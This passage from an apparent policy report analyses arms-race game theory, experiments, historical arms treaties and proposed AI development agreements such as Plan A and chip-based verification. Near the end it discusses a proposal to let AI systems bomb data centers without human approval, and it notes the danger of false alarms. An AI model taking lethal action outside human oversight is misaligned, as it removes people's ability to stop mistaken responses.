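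The punishment condition also helps predict how often subjects cooperate. By the seventh game, 14 percent cooperated in the first round when the payoffs ruled out lasting cooperation in equilibrium, and 49 percent did when the payoffs allowed it. But about half the subjects still defected in the first round when lasting cooperation was possible.

Dal Bó and Fréchette traced much of the shortfall to doubts about the other player. Suppose a state with a δ of 0.9 thinks its rival will either play grim trigger or race from the start. With the missile payoffs, playing grim trigger is worthwhile if the state sees at least a 6 percent chance that its rival will do the same, because trying restraint loses only one point if the rival races. If the race is milder and gives each side 2.5 points a year instead of 1, that chance must be at least 50 percent, even though both versions meet the punishment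 condition. In the experiments, cooperation was common only when players needed little confidence in each other.

The surveyed experiments also show which threats people use. One of them asked subjects to write down a complete plan for a game in which cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.72. When the chance of another round was 50 percent, 53 percent of subjects planned to race throughout and 11 percent chose grim trigger or Tit for Tat. When the chance was 90 percent, only 14 percent planned to race throughout, while 17 percent chose grim trigger and 39 percent chose Tit for Tat. Many people therefore threaten to punish, but at the 90 percent chance more of them preferred a punishment that ends when the other side returns to cooperation.

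### When winning removes the rival

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) used the same three chances of continuation as Dal Bó (0, 50 and 75 percent) and got the opposite result. Its 72 subjects, recruited at the University of California, Los Angeles, could settle or fight over a prize of 100 points. If both settled, they split the prize and each paid 30 for arms, leaving 20 each per round. If either chose to fight, a random draw picked the winner. The fight destroyed 30 points in the first round. In every later round, the winner took all 100 points and no longer paid for arms, and the loser got nothing.

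| Chance of another round | Expected value of settling | Expected value of fighting | Subjects choosing to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

This is what the theory of elimination predicts. The experiment shows that people are more willing to gamble on eliminating a rival when the winnings last longer. It doesn't show that the threat of punishment fails, because each subject made a single choice that settled the whole game and so had no way to punish anyone. At 50 and 75 percent, fighting also had the higher expected value for both players, so peace would have been better for a pair that fought only if the players disliked risk. Even with no future at all, when fighting made no sense, about a quarter of the choices were to fight. Almost half the pairs fought, because one player was enough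 to start a conflict.

In an earlier bargaining experiment by Tingley, one side expected its rival to grow stronger and could not trust it to keep the current terms. A higher chance of continued interaction also made war more likely in that experiment. *The Costs of Conflict* changed another part of the McBride and Skaperdas design by letting the damage from a conflict depend on how heavily the two sides were armed, and argued that cooperation is then more likely. This is relevant to nuclear rivals, whose weapons would destroy much of what they were fighting over.

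### Building rockets out of fear

In both of those experiments, subjects could gain by fighting. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, removed that motive. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for a game of 13 rounds. Each player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars a round from a lottery and could spend one dollar on a "rocket". A player could strike for another 1.50. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all their past lottery earnings and 90 percent of their future ones, and could never strike back. If both players had the same number of rockets, a strike ruined both.

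Attacking earned players no money. Two players who cared only about their earnings, and knew this about each other, would therefore neither arm nor attack, but many players did both.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which somebody struck | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, each sees the other's rockets | 45% (13 of 29) | $7.22 |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 10% (3 of 29) | $7.60 |
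| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 70% (21 of 30) | $2.43 |
| The same head start, with trade | 27% (7 of 26) | $3.27 |

In the first version, no player struck while both had the same number of rockets. In 17 pairs one player got ahead, and in 13 of those the leader struck, usually as soon as it had the advantage. The other 12 pairs bought a rocket at every opportunity and stayed at peace. Matching a rival's arms therefore prevented attacks but not the arms race. The players in those 12 pairs were already in the race that reversion threatens as punishment, and with no agreement to return to, they kept buying rockets.

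Most strikes in the third version happened when the head start was small, with 15 of the 21 coming when the players were only half a rocket apart. Most of the peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half rockets, which the weaker player could not close in a single round. This fits Fearon's argument that stability depends on how much a state can build before its rival reacts.

Players struck far less often when they could not see each other's rockets, because they could never be sure of winning. This suggests that inspections can be dangerous because they can reveal when a rival is weak. Coe and Vaynman blamed this danger for the rarity of arms control. The result does not refute the case for monitoring, however, since secrecy did not reduce spending on rockets and would also hide cheating in a real agreement.

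Trade had a large effect as well. In the fourth version, the two players could divide an extra seven dollars every round for as long as neither had struck. In the language of the punishment condition, this raised the value of restraint and made its loss a more serious penalty. (Abbink and colleagues added this version after seeing how often the head start led to strikes.)

### An AI race with a prize at the end

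The experiment closest to this report's subject is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing one competitor to develop a technology and chose safe or unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved the company forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5. Players also earned points each round, with the player's own payoff listed first in each cell.

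| | Competitor plays safe | Competitor plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, for an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

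Only winning companies, including those that tied, could suffer a "setback" and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, from zero up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. The loser kept its points from the rounds, however often it had played unsafe.

In each round, the game is Deadlock rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. Over the whole race, the prize and the danger change the players' incentives. The next table gives the expected total for players who never change their choice.

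| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, the race is still Deadlock. At 60 and 90 percent it is a Stag Hunt, because a player who is unsafe throughout does worse than under mutual safety, even if the rival never responds. The race would be a Prisoner's Dilemma if the maximum risk were between about 13 and 51 percent, but none of the three versions falls in that range.

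Players can change their choices, though, and can gain a lot from a little cheating. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the race lasts five rounds. A player who is unsafe once against a rival who is always safe wins by half a step, with an 18 percent chance of a setback. The player earns about 87 points on average, compared with 55 for sharing the prize.

Everyone sees the last round's choices, so a player can punish a rival's unsafe development by reverting to unsafe development too. This punishment is weaker than in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who responds this way stays half a step behind for as long as the leader keeps going, and loses the prize if the race ends before they respond. Players earn about 5 to 22 points in total from the rounds of an average race, while the prize is worth 100, so the design mostly rewards finishing first.

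As in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the follower can retaliate by racing without facing the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han found that at a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium among four simple strategies is to start safe and then copy the other player. At 10 and 60 percent, the equilibrium strategies start unsafe.

People often raced in every version. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. Willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict people's choices.

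The other player's behavior mattered much more. Among players who had just played safe from an average position, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the competitor had just played unsafe. This tendency to answer racing with racing makes the threat of returning to an arms race believable.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just been unsafe themselves, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to stay unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they call the analysis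 exploratory. A new experiment would be needed to establish that falling behind makes people reckless.

The experiment also does not show that fear of retaliation led anyone to choose the safe option. Testing that would require comparison pairs who could not see each other's choices or could not respond to them. All the pairs could do both, and more than half of their choices were unsafe.

### Language models in the same race

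A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, and compared 60 records of play from each model with records from 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafe 22 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent.

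The averages don't show how differently the players chose their moves. For people, the competitor's last move was the best predictor of the next choice, accounting for about half of the information a statistical model could use to predict it. Claude Sonnet 5 was similar. GPT-5-nano's choices depended far more on its position in the race and almost not at all on the competitor's last move. Claude Opus 5 nearly always played unsafe when the maximum risk was low and nearly always safe when it was high, which roughly matches the choices with the highest expected totals in the table. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but followed no clear rule.

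A threat to retaliate deters only a player that takes retaliation into account. On this evidence, it might restrain some models but not others. But telling a model that it was a cautious or a daring executive changed its rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Whoever writes an agent's instructions may therefore have more influence on its choices than the payoffs do.

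It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Stronger models would probably do better. Still, the study is a poor guide to how an AI system advising a government would handle an arms agreement. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested.

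### Fear of a race, or no wish to build?

In real arms agreements, unlike in experiments, nobody knows the payoffs. A government may keep to a limit because it fears the race that would follow a violation or because it does not want more weapons, and its compliance looks the same in both cases. Fear is the better explanation if the government planned to build more weapons, dropped those plans because it expected to do badly in a race, and became less willing to comply when that expectation changed.

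The naval treaties between the world wars meet this test better than most agreements. In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning large battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended most of these programs, halted battleship construction for ten years with a few exceptions, and fixed the American, British and Japanese battleship fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted smaller shares.

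The three leading powers expected different things from a renewed race. The United States had the industry to outbuild everyone, but Congress did not want to pay for it. Britain was heavily in debt after the First World War and stood to lose its traditional lead to the Americans. Japan had the most obvious reason to resent the limits, but it was already spending around a third of its national budget on the navy. Its chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, in effect applied the punishment condition when he argued that the much richer United States would pull further ahead in an open race, so a fixed 60 percent was better than what Japan could expect without a treaty.

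Japan and Britain kept building the types of warship that the Washington treaty of 1922 did not limit, so a lack of interest in building warships cannot explain their restraint. The treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, and competition shifted to them until the London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. Lack of interest explains American compliance much better. The United States stayed well below its allowance for years, and Congress did not authorize building up to the treaty limits until 1934.

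Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Officers who had always opposed the ratio had by then gained control of naval policy, and relations with Washington and London had worsened since Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931. Japan demanded equality, which the United States and Britain refused. Its naval planners also judged the race differently from Katō. They hoped to offset American numbers with a few battleships larger than any the United States had. The United States could not easily match them with ships that still fit through the Panama Canal. The threat of a race remained, but the people in charge no longer thought a race would leave Japan worse off than the treaty did.

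Katō turned out to be right. In 1940 Congress authorized expanding the American fleet by about 70 percent, which Japan could not match. The punishment was severe, but it came years after the decision it was supposed to deter, and the officers who made that decision had underestimated it.

Few of the governments involved behaved as grim trigger requires. Japan and Italy built heavy cruisers above the 10,000-ton limit, and no power went back to unlimited building in response. The 1930 treaty also allowed a milder response than a full race. If construction by a country outside the treaty threatened a member's security, that member could exceed its limits, and the other members could then increase theirs in proportion. Japan ended the system by leaving openly, as the treaty allowed. The threat of a race therefore has to deter lawful withdrawal as well as secret cheating, though a state that withdraws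 gives up the advantage of surprise.

### The disarmament talks of the 1950s

The disarmament talks of the mid-1950s produced no treaty, so they can't show whether the threat of a renewed arms race secures compliance. They do show what happens when one side may not dislike the race enough to want a treaty. According to *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 1990), the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms by May 1955, after Moscow had accepted much of what Western governments had asked for. In September, Washington put all its earlier positions on hold. Evangelista concluded from declassified American documents that the US government had not wanted an agreement, and that the game was Deadlock.

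The Soviet Union then announced troop cuts of its own, in 1955 and again in 1956. Two theories of cooperation suggested that such cuts might lead a rival to cooperate. Under Tit for Tat, a rival should answer a cooperative move with one of its own. GRIT, short for "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction", recommends a series of unilateral concessions to convince a suspicious rival of one's peaceful intentions. The cuts did not lead to a treaty. Evangelista thought that Tit for Tat was wrong to treat each country as a single player, because this ignores pressure for arms from inside the government, and that GRIT put too much weight on leaders' misperceptions. If powerful officials prefer to keep arming, correcting their view of the enemy may change little.

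Fearon, by contrast, read the same years as hard bargaining between governments that both disliked the race. The failure of the talks alone is not enough to tell which reading is right. But the talks failed after American diplomats had spent years proposing disarmament plans, which suggests that outsiders can infer little from a government's participation in negotiations.

### New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Both met the limits by the 2018 deadline. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to stay within the numerical limits.

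The United States called the suspension invalid and withheld its own data and notifications in response, but did not use the breach as a reason to deploy more warheads. This was closer to Tit for Tat than to grim trigger, since the United States matched the loss of transparency and both sides left the central limits in place.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a formal replacement. President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. Later that month Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. Lavrov's statement is a conditional threat of the kind the models describe, made with no treaty in force.

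It is harder to say whether fear of a race kept the two countries within the limits. Both could have exceeded them fairly quickly by loading stored warheads onto missiles already deployed. Each had a reason not to, because the other would probably have done the same, leaving neither safer. But neither seemed eager for a larger force during most of the treaty's life. Both were busy replacing old missiles, submarines and bombers, several of those programs were late, and 1,550 warheads were already enough to destroy the other country. For the years up to about 2020, lack of interest explains compliance at least as well as fear does.

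That explanation has become weaker since then, at least for the United States. China's arsenal has grown rapidly, and some American strategists want more deployed warheads so that the country can deter China and Russia at once. If the United States still holds back, the prospect of a Russian response will be a more plausible reason than it was in 2011. If it builds, it may be reacting to China, which New START never bound. Russia would then face a larger American force even though Russia had not cheated. If Russia returned to the race in response, it would be punishing the United States for a decision that had little to do with Russia.

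## Can an AI agreement be designed so that cheating and racing does not pay?

Japan left the naval treaties when its planners came to expect more gain from a race than from the limits. People drafting an AI agreement can't control such expectations, but they can affect what a government gains or loses by cheating. They can increase the benefits of restraint, shorten a cheater's head start, introduce the limits in smaller steps, or add other penalties to the return to racing. Each option has drawbacks, and some work against each other.

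### Paying the leader to join

A state that is far ahead may refuse to sign at all. Aarne and Petrie treated joining an agreement as the same choice as staying in one, except that the rivals start from unequal positions. Suppose restraint is worth 1 to the leader, and the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning an open race. It will join only if W(1 − d), the value of winning times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, is at most 1.25. If winning is worth 1.5, the risk of catastrophe must therefore be at least about 17 percent. Aarne and Petrie thought such a leader might well join, but the risk in their example is 10 percent, so the leader would do better by racing, which is worth 1.08.

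They suggested that the laggard could offer concessions. It would get only 0.27 from the race, so it could give up 0.08 of its payoff from the agreement and still be much better off than if it raced. But the concession would leave it with 0.92 from the agreement, so it would have less to lose by cheating. It would cheat if a head start gave it a 68 percent chance of winning, compared with 74 percent without the concession.

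This limits what concessions can do. To keep a state from cheating, the agreement must give it at least W(1 − d) times its chance of winning if it cheats first, and the two states have total benefits of 2 to share. Suppose that by cheating first the leader could raise its chance of winning from 80 to 90 percent, and the laggard could raise its own from 20 to 40 percent. Their combined head start is 10 + 20 = 30 points. The table shows the largest combined head start at which some division of the benefits still keeps both from cheating.

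| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (d) | Leader's payoff from an open race | Laggard's payoff from an open race | Largest combined head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | 48 points |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | 0.24 | 67 points |
| 2 | 10% | 1.44 | 0.36 | 11 points |
| 2 | 30% | 1.12 | 0.28 | 43 points |
| 3 | 10% | 2.16 | 0.54 | None |

Concessions can compensate a state that is ahead, but they are a poor substitute for detecting cheating quickly. The calculation also assumes that a concession does not affect who would win a race, which is false if the concession is computing power.

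The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Developers publish their research, and companies in other countries catch up. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that China would accept because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Other countries would get data centers, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. The United States, which is ahead, makes the concessions. Tom Davidson objected in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that China would be much more likely to win a race if the deal later collapsed.

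Shared income is safer than published algorithms because it helps a rival less in a race, and the other side can cut it off after a violation. A benefit discourages cheating only if the cheater would lose it, and published algorithms can't be taken back.

Aarne and Petrie also discussed letting the leader keep its lead. In return, the leader would promise not to develop weapons that could defeat the laggard's nuclear deterrent, and mechanisms built into its chips would be used to verify this. A leader would like this arrangement, but a laggard has good reason to refuse. By the time somebody invented a dangerous weapon that the promise did not cover, the laggard might be too far behind to bargain. It may do better to demand a guaranteed balance of power early, while it still has military and economic leverage.

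Access to chips can also be a reward for joining. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a full treaty that would ban training above a fixed amount of computation. Members could make and use AI chips under supervision, and would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. Part of the reward is that other members would not attack a member's supervised data centers, which is as much a threat as a benefit to a country considering whether to join, because it implies that its data centers might be attacked if it stays out.

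### Keeping the means to race

A cheater's head start is shorter if its rival can start racing at once. This is the main advantage of what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, in which chips report how they are being used but do not block forbidden uses. If one side cheats, the other can drop the limits the same day, so the cheater's chance of winning stays fairly close to one half.

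The alternative is a ruleset-based agreement, in which the chips enforce the limits themselves. They might block the training of a model above a certain size unless it passed safety checks, and the rules could change only if all the members, or a large fraction of them, signed the change. A state could leave only gradually, by making chips without the device, which would give others time to react.

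One state might find a way around the device. Tampering with chips one at a time would be slow, but a software flaw could free a huge number at once while the rival's chips remained restricted. The cheater could then withhold its signature from any change that would free the rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie concluded that verification alone would probably be more stable, unless one side could win the race before the other had time to respond. With nearly instant verification, that would mean winning within hours, which they thought implausible in 2025.

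Whether it stays implausible depends on how much computing power accumulates under the agreement. Plan A pauses the development of better AI software in about 2030 but lets countries keep building data centers. Davidson worked out what would happen if the deal then collapsed and developers used their AI systems to improve AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes this process about five times as fast. The table applies that estimate to a race that would have taken one year in 2030.

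| Year of collapse | Computing power, compared with 2030 | Length of the race | Share of the race completed in three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | 1 year | 1% |
| 2033 | 100 times | About 15 days | 21% |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours | All of it |

If detecting a violation and responding take three days, the cheater's head start is trivial in 2030 but decides the race in 2040. By then, the injured state would still have its data centers but no time to use them. The cheater could also immediately adopt every software technique the agreement had banned in the meantime. The growth rates are rough, and bottlenecks might slow the race, but the head start grows as long as computing power accumulates faster than detection improves.

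A more dangerous race makes cheating less attractive. But agreements can also collapse for other reasons, such as a war over Taiwan, and then both sides face the greater danger even though neither has cheated. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe rises from 10 to 30 percent, each side's payoff from the race falls from 0.68 to 0.53. The extra speed matters a great deal to someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, though Davidson noted that it matters little to someone who already considers catastrophe almost certain.

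Negotiators could instead limit the hardware. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let its governing council cap yearly chip production, so that nobody could build up enough chips for a quick breakout. They also considered destroying existing chips and dismantling the supply chain. A cheater might then need a decade or more to rebuild, and chip factories are hard to hide. The other side would also have lost the means to race, but detecting the cheating a few months late would matter much less in a ten-year race than in a two-week one. Scher and colleagues decided against destroying the chips and supply chain because the world would also lose the use of today's AI, and because they were optimistic about verification.

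Davidson preferred to ban new data centers and let software improve slowly. If such a deal collapsed, the rivals would need time to build more computing power. But software leaks to hidden projects more easily, and Davidson accepted that gaining capability through more computing power is probably safer. The argument for starting with software is that countries can add data centers later but would be very reluctant to demolish ones already in use.

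In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, called this a reasonable alternative. His main objection was that people can destroy a data center but can't uninvent an algorithm. Plan A therefore depends on somebody being willing to destroy the data centers.

### Taking small steps

A step toward an agreement is small enough if a state that cheated on it would not gain a winning lead. In Aarne and Petrie's example, cheating is worthwhile once the cheater's chance of winning passes 74 percent. Suppose two equal rivals adopt all the limits at once, and a state that ignored them could raise its chance from 50 to 80 percent before the other noticed. Each would then have a reason to cheat. If they instead adopt the limits in three steps worth 10 percentage points each, a cheater caught after one step has only a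 60 percent chance, so cheating is not worthwhile. Each side must be able to check one step before it takes the next, because a state that cheated on all three unnoticed would still reach 80 percent.

Introducing the limits in small steps protects the two sides only until all the limits apply. After that, a state can break them all at once, so the complete agreement has to meet the punishment condition on its own. Steps that are slow to reverse, such as closing a chip factory, protect both sides for longer.

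Scher and colleagues outlined a path to their treaty in stages, as one possibility rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, early tracking of chips, and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and in the fourth, put the treaty into effect.

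These stages build trust and technical skill, but the burden is spread very unevenly, with most of the binding limits taking effect together in the fourth stage. As with shallow arms treaties, compliance with the first two stages would reveal little, because a government would give up almost nothing by complying. A first stage that stopped one large training run on each side would be a better test.

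Plan A spreads the burden more evenly. According to Alexander, the two countries would set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it for both at the same time and rate. Each country could always expect another increase, which it would lose by cheating. But the ceiling has to keep up with what the available chips and algorithms would allow, because if it lags far behind, a country gains more by ignoring it.

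Alexander also wanted the agreement to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because arms agreements tend to break down and some chips will stay hidden. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to become decisive. But a planned end creates a problem, because the threat of a race deters less when the prize is close, as Abraham and colleagues' model showed. The last increases in the ceiling should therefore probably be the smallest.

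### What would follow a violation?

In Aarne and Petrie's verification-based agreement, the main penalty for cheating is a return to racing. They thought an agreement could survive a small violation if the cheater had not gained much, and suggested that the cheater could win back trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. A government might accept this kind of penance more readily than pausing its own development while its rival raced. But after finding one secret data center, the rival would still wonder whether there were others.

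Scher and colleagues do not include a return to racing among their penalties because they think a race by anyone would threaten everyone. Under their draft agreement, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the governing council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on an AI project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its data centers. A member with credible evidence may also take such actions without waiting for the council, which reviews them afterwards.

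A state that wants to leave the treaty must give a year's notice and use that year to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. These terms address the kind of lawful withdrawal that ended the naval treaties. However, a state determined to race has little reason to help disarm itself, and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed its departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

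The procedure's weak point is that inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of the council, whose first members are the United States and China. As the article is worded, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The two governments would then have to rely on their own intelligence to decide whether to use force.

Force may also deter less than it seems to. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 2, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and a cheater has a 70 percent chance of winning, so that cheating is worth 1.26. If a rival's sabotage only returns the cheater to its position under the agreement, cheating is still worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If sabotage leaves the cheater with 0.5, a success rate of about 34 percent is enough to deter it, and if sabotage leaves it with nothing, about 21 percent is enough. In 1960, Iklé made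 the same argument about restoring a cheater to its earlier position.

Scher and colleagues require Protective Actions to stop once the danger ends, and rule out regime change and permanent occupation. These limits make escalation less likely, but they also bring the actions closer to merely restoring the situation before the violation. The loss of hardware, sanctions and extra monitoring would then have to supply most of the deterrence.

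Members also promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression or retaliate for it, but that promise is hard to believe when the target has nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite three precedents for the use of force: the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so these cases are better evidence that strong states will attack the programs of weaker ones than that the United States or China would attack the other.

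### Threatening sabotage

States can threaten sabotage without a treaty. This idea is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reduces the argument to three premises: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, China will therefore sabotage the American project, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

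The last premise is the most doubtful. If the United States thinks China would back down first, it will continue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that the threat works only if governments share certain beliefs, especially that going ahead carries a serious risk of sabotage or war. They also expected it to work only temporarily, because better chips and algorithms will keep shrinking the projects that a rival has to find. States might also want AI systems that strongly favor their own side and police its rivals, which could make the systems more likely to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum weighed these drawbacks against the extra time for safety research and the risk that an unrestrained race would also escalate to war.

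Plan A is designed to make sabotage less likely to start a war. American companies would build their new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, and Chinese companies would build theirs in a country such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize or destroy the other's data centers without attacking the other's home territory. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival government. Kokotajlo calls this "mutually assured compute destruction" and intends it to return both sides roughly to where they stood before the deal.

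Davidson doubted that anyone would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centers. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or it could race and keep its own. Nuclear deterrence discourages a first strike because the other side would strike back. Here the punishment is itself a first strike, so the fear of retaliation would discourage China from punishing the United States.

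Destruction might even worsen China's position in the race that followed. Under Plan A, each country keeps a reserve of chips that its rival cannot reach, in proportion to the chips it had before the deal. In 2040 China would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States, but its reserve would be only a tenth the size of the American one. The reserves are a concession that helps bring the leader into the agreement, but they weaken the threat that the laggard can use to enforce it.

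The destruction required would also grow each year. To prevent a quick recovery, China would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centers, and it would lose its own. Davidson estimated that both sides would eventually lose most of their physical economies.

Aarne and Petrie's payoffs show when the threat is believable. If the American head start has raised the United States' chance of winning to 80 percent, racing is worth 0.27 to China, assuming that defeat is worth nothing. China should then destroy the data centers if it expects the outcome to be worth more than 0.27. But if China thinks an American victory would leave it with half of what it has under the agreement, racing is worth 0.63, and destruction is much harder to justify. A cheater that can persuade its rival that defeat will be bearable is therefore fairly safe from attack.

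Kokotajlo agreed that the cost would be huge but considered this an advantage, because governments would then destroy data centers only to stop something worse, and would handle trade disputes and other smaller provocations with tariffs and ordinary diplomacy. Kokotajlo also conceded that governments might not carry out the threat if someone tested it. A new American president might decide that superintelligence had become safe to build, and other governments, thinking this was probably true, might not dare to wreck their economies over the remaining risk. Kokotajlo thought the world would still be better off than without the deal, because it would have gained several years to study the danger.

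That is a fair defense of Plan A as a way to buy time, but it accepts that the threat covers only violations that look frightening. A state could make many advances, each too small or too ambiguous to justify the response. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan describes in detail how each side would monitor and destroy the other's computing power but does not establish how they would decide what counts as a violation. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the blogger Dave Friedman argues that monitoring can reveal a breach but gives neither state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as leaders, technology and relative power change.

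More participants would make enforcement even harder. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would have to be within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. Neither country alone could then stop a European project, and Davidson worried that Europe might cheat together with one of them.

Davidson suggested that the threat might be made credible by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers when they detect a violation, without asking a human. A cheater could then no longer count on the other side hesitating, but nobody could stop a mistaken response. If the system had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, then over the ten years of Plan A it would have a nearly 10 percent chance of destroying the data centers of two countries that had both kept the agreement.
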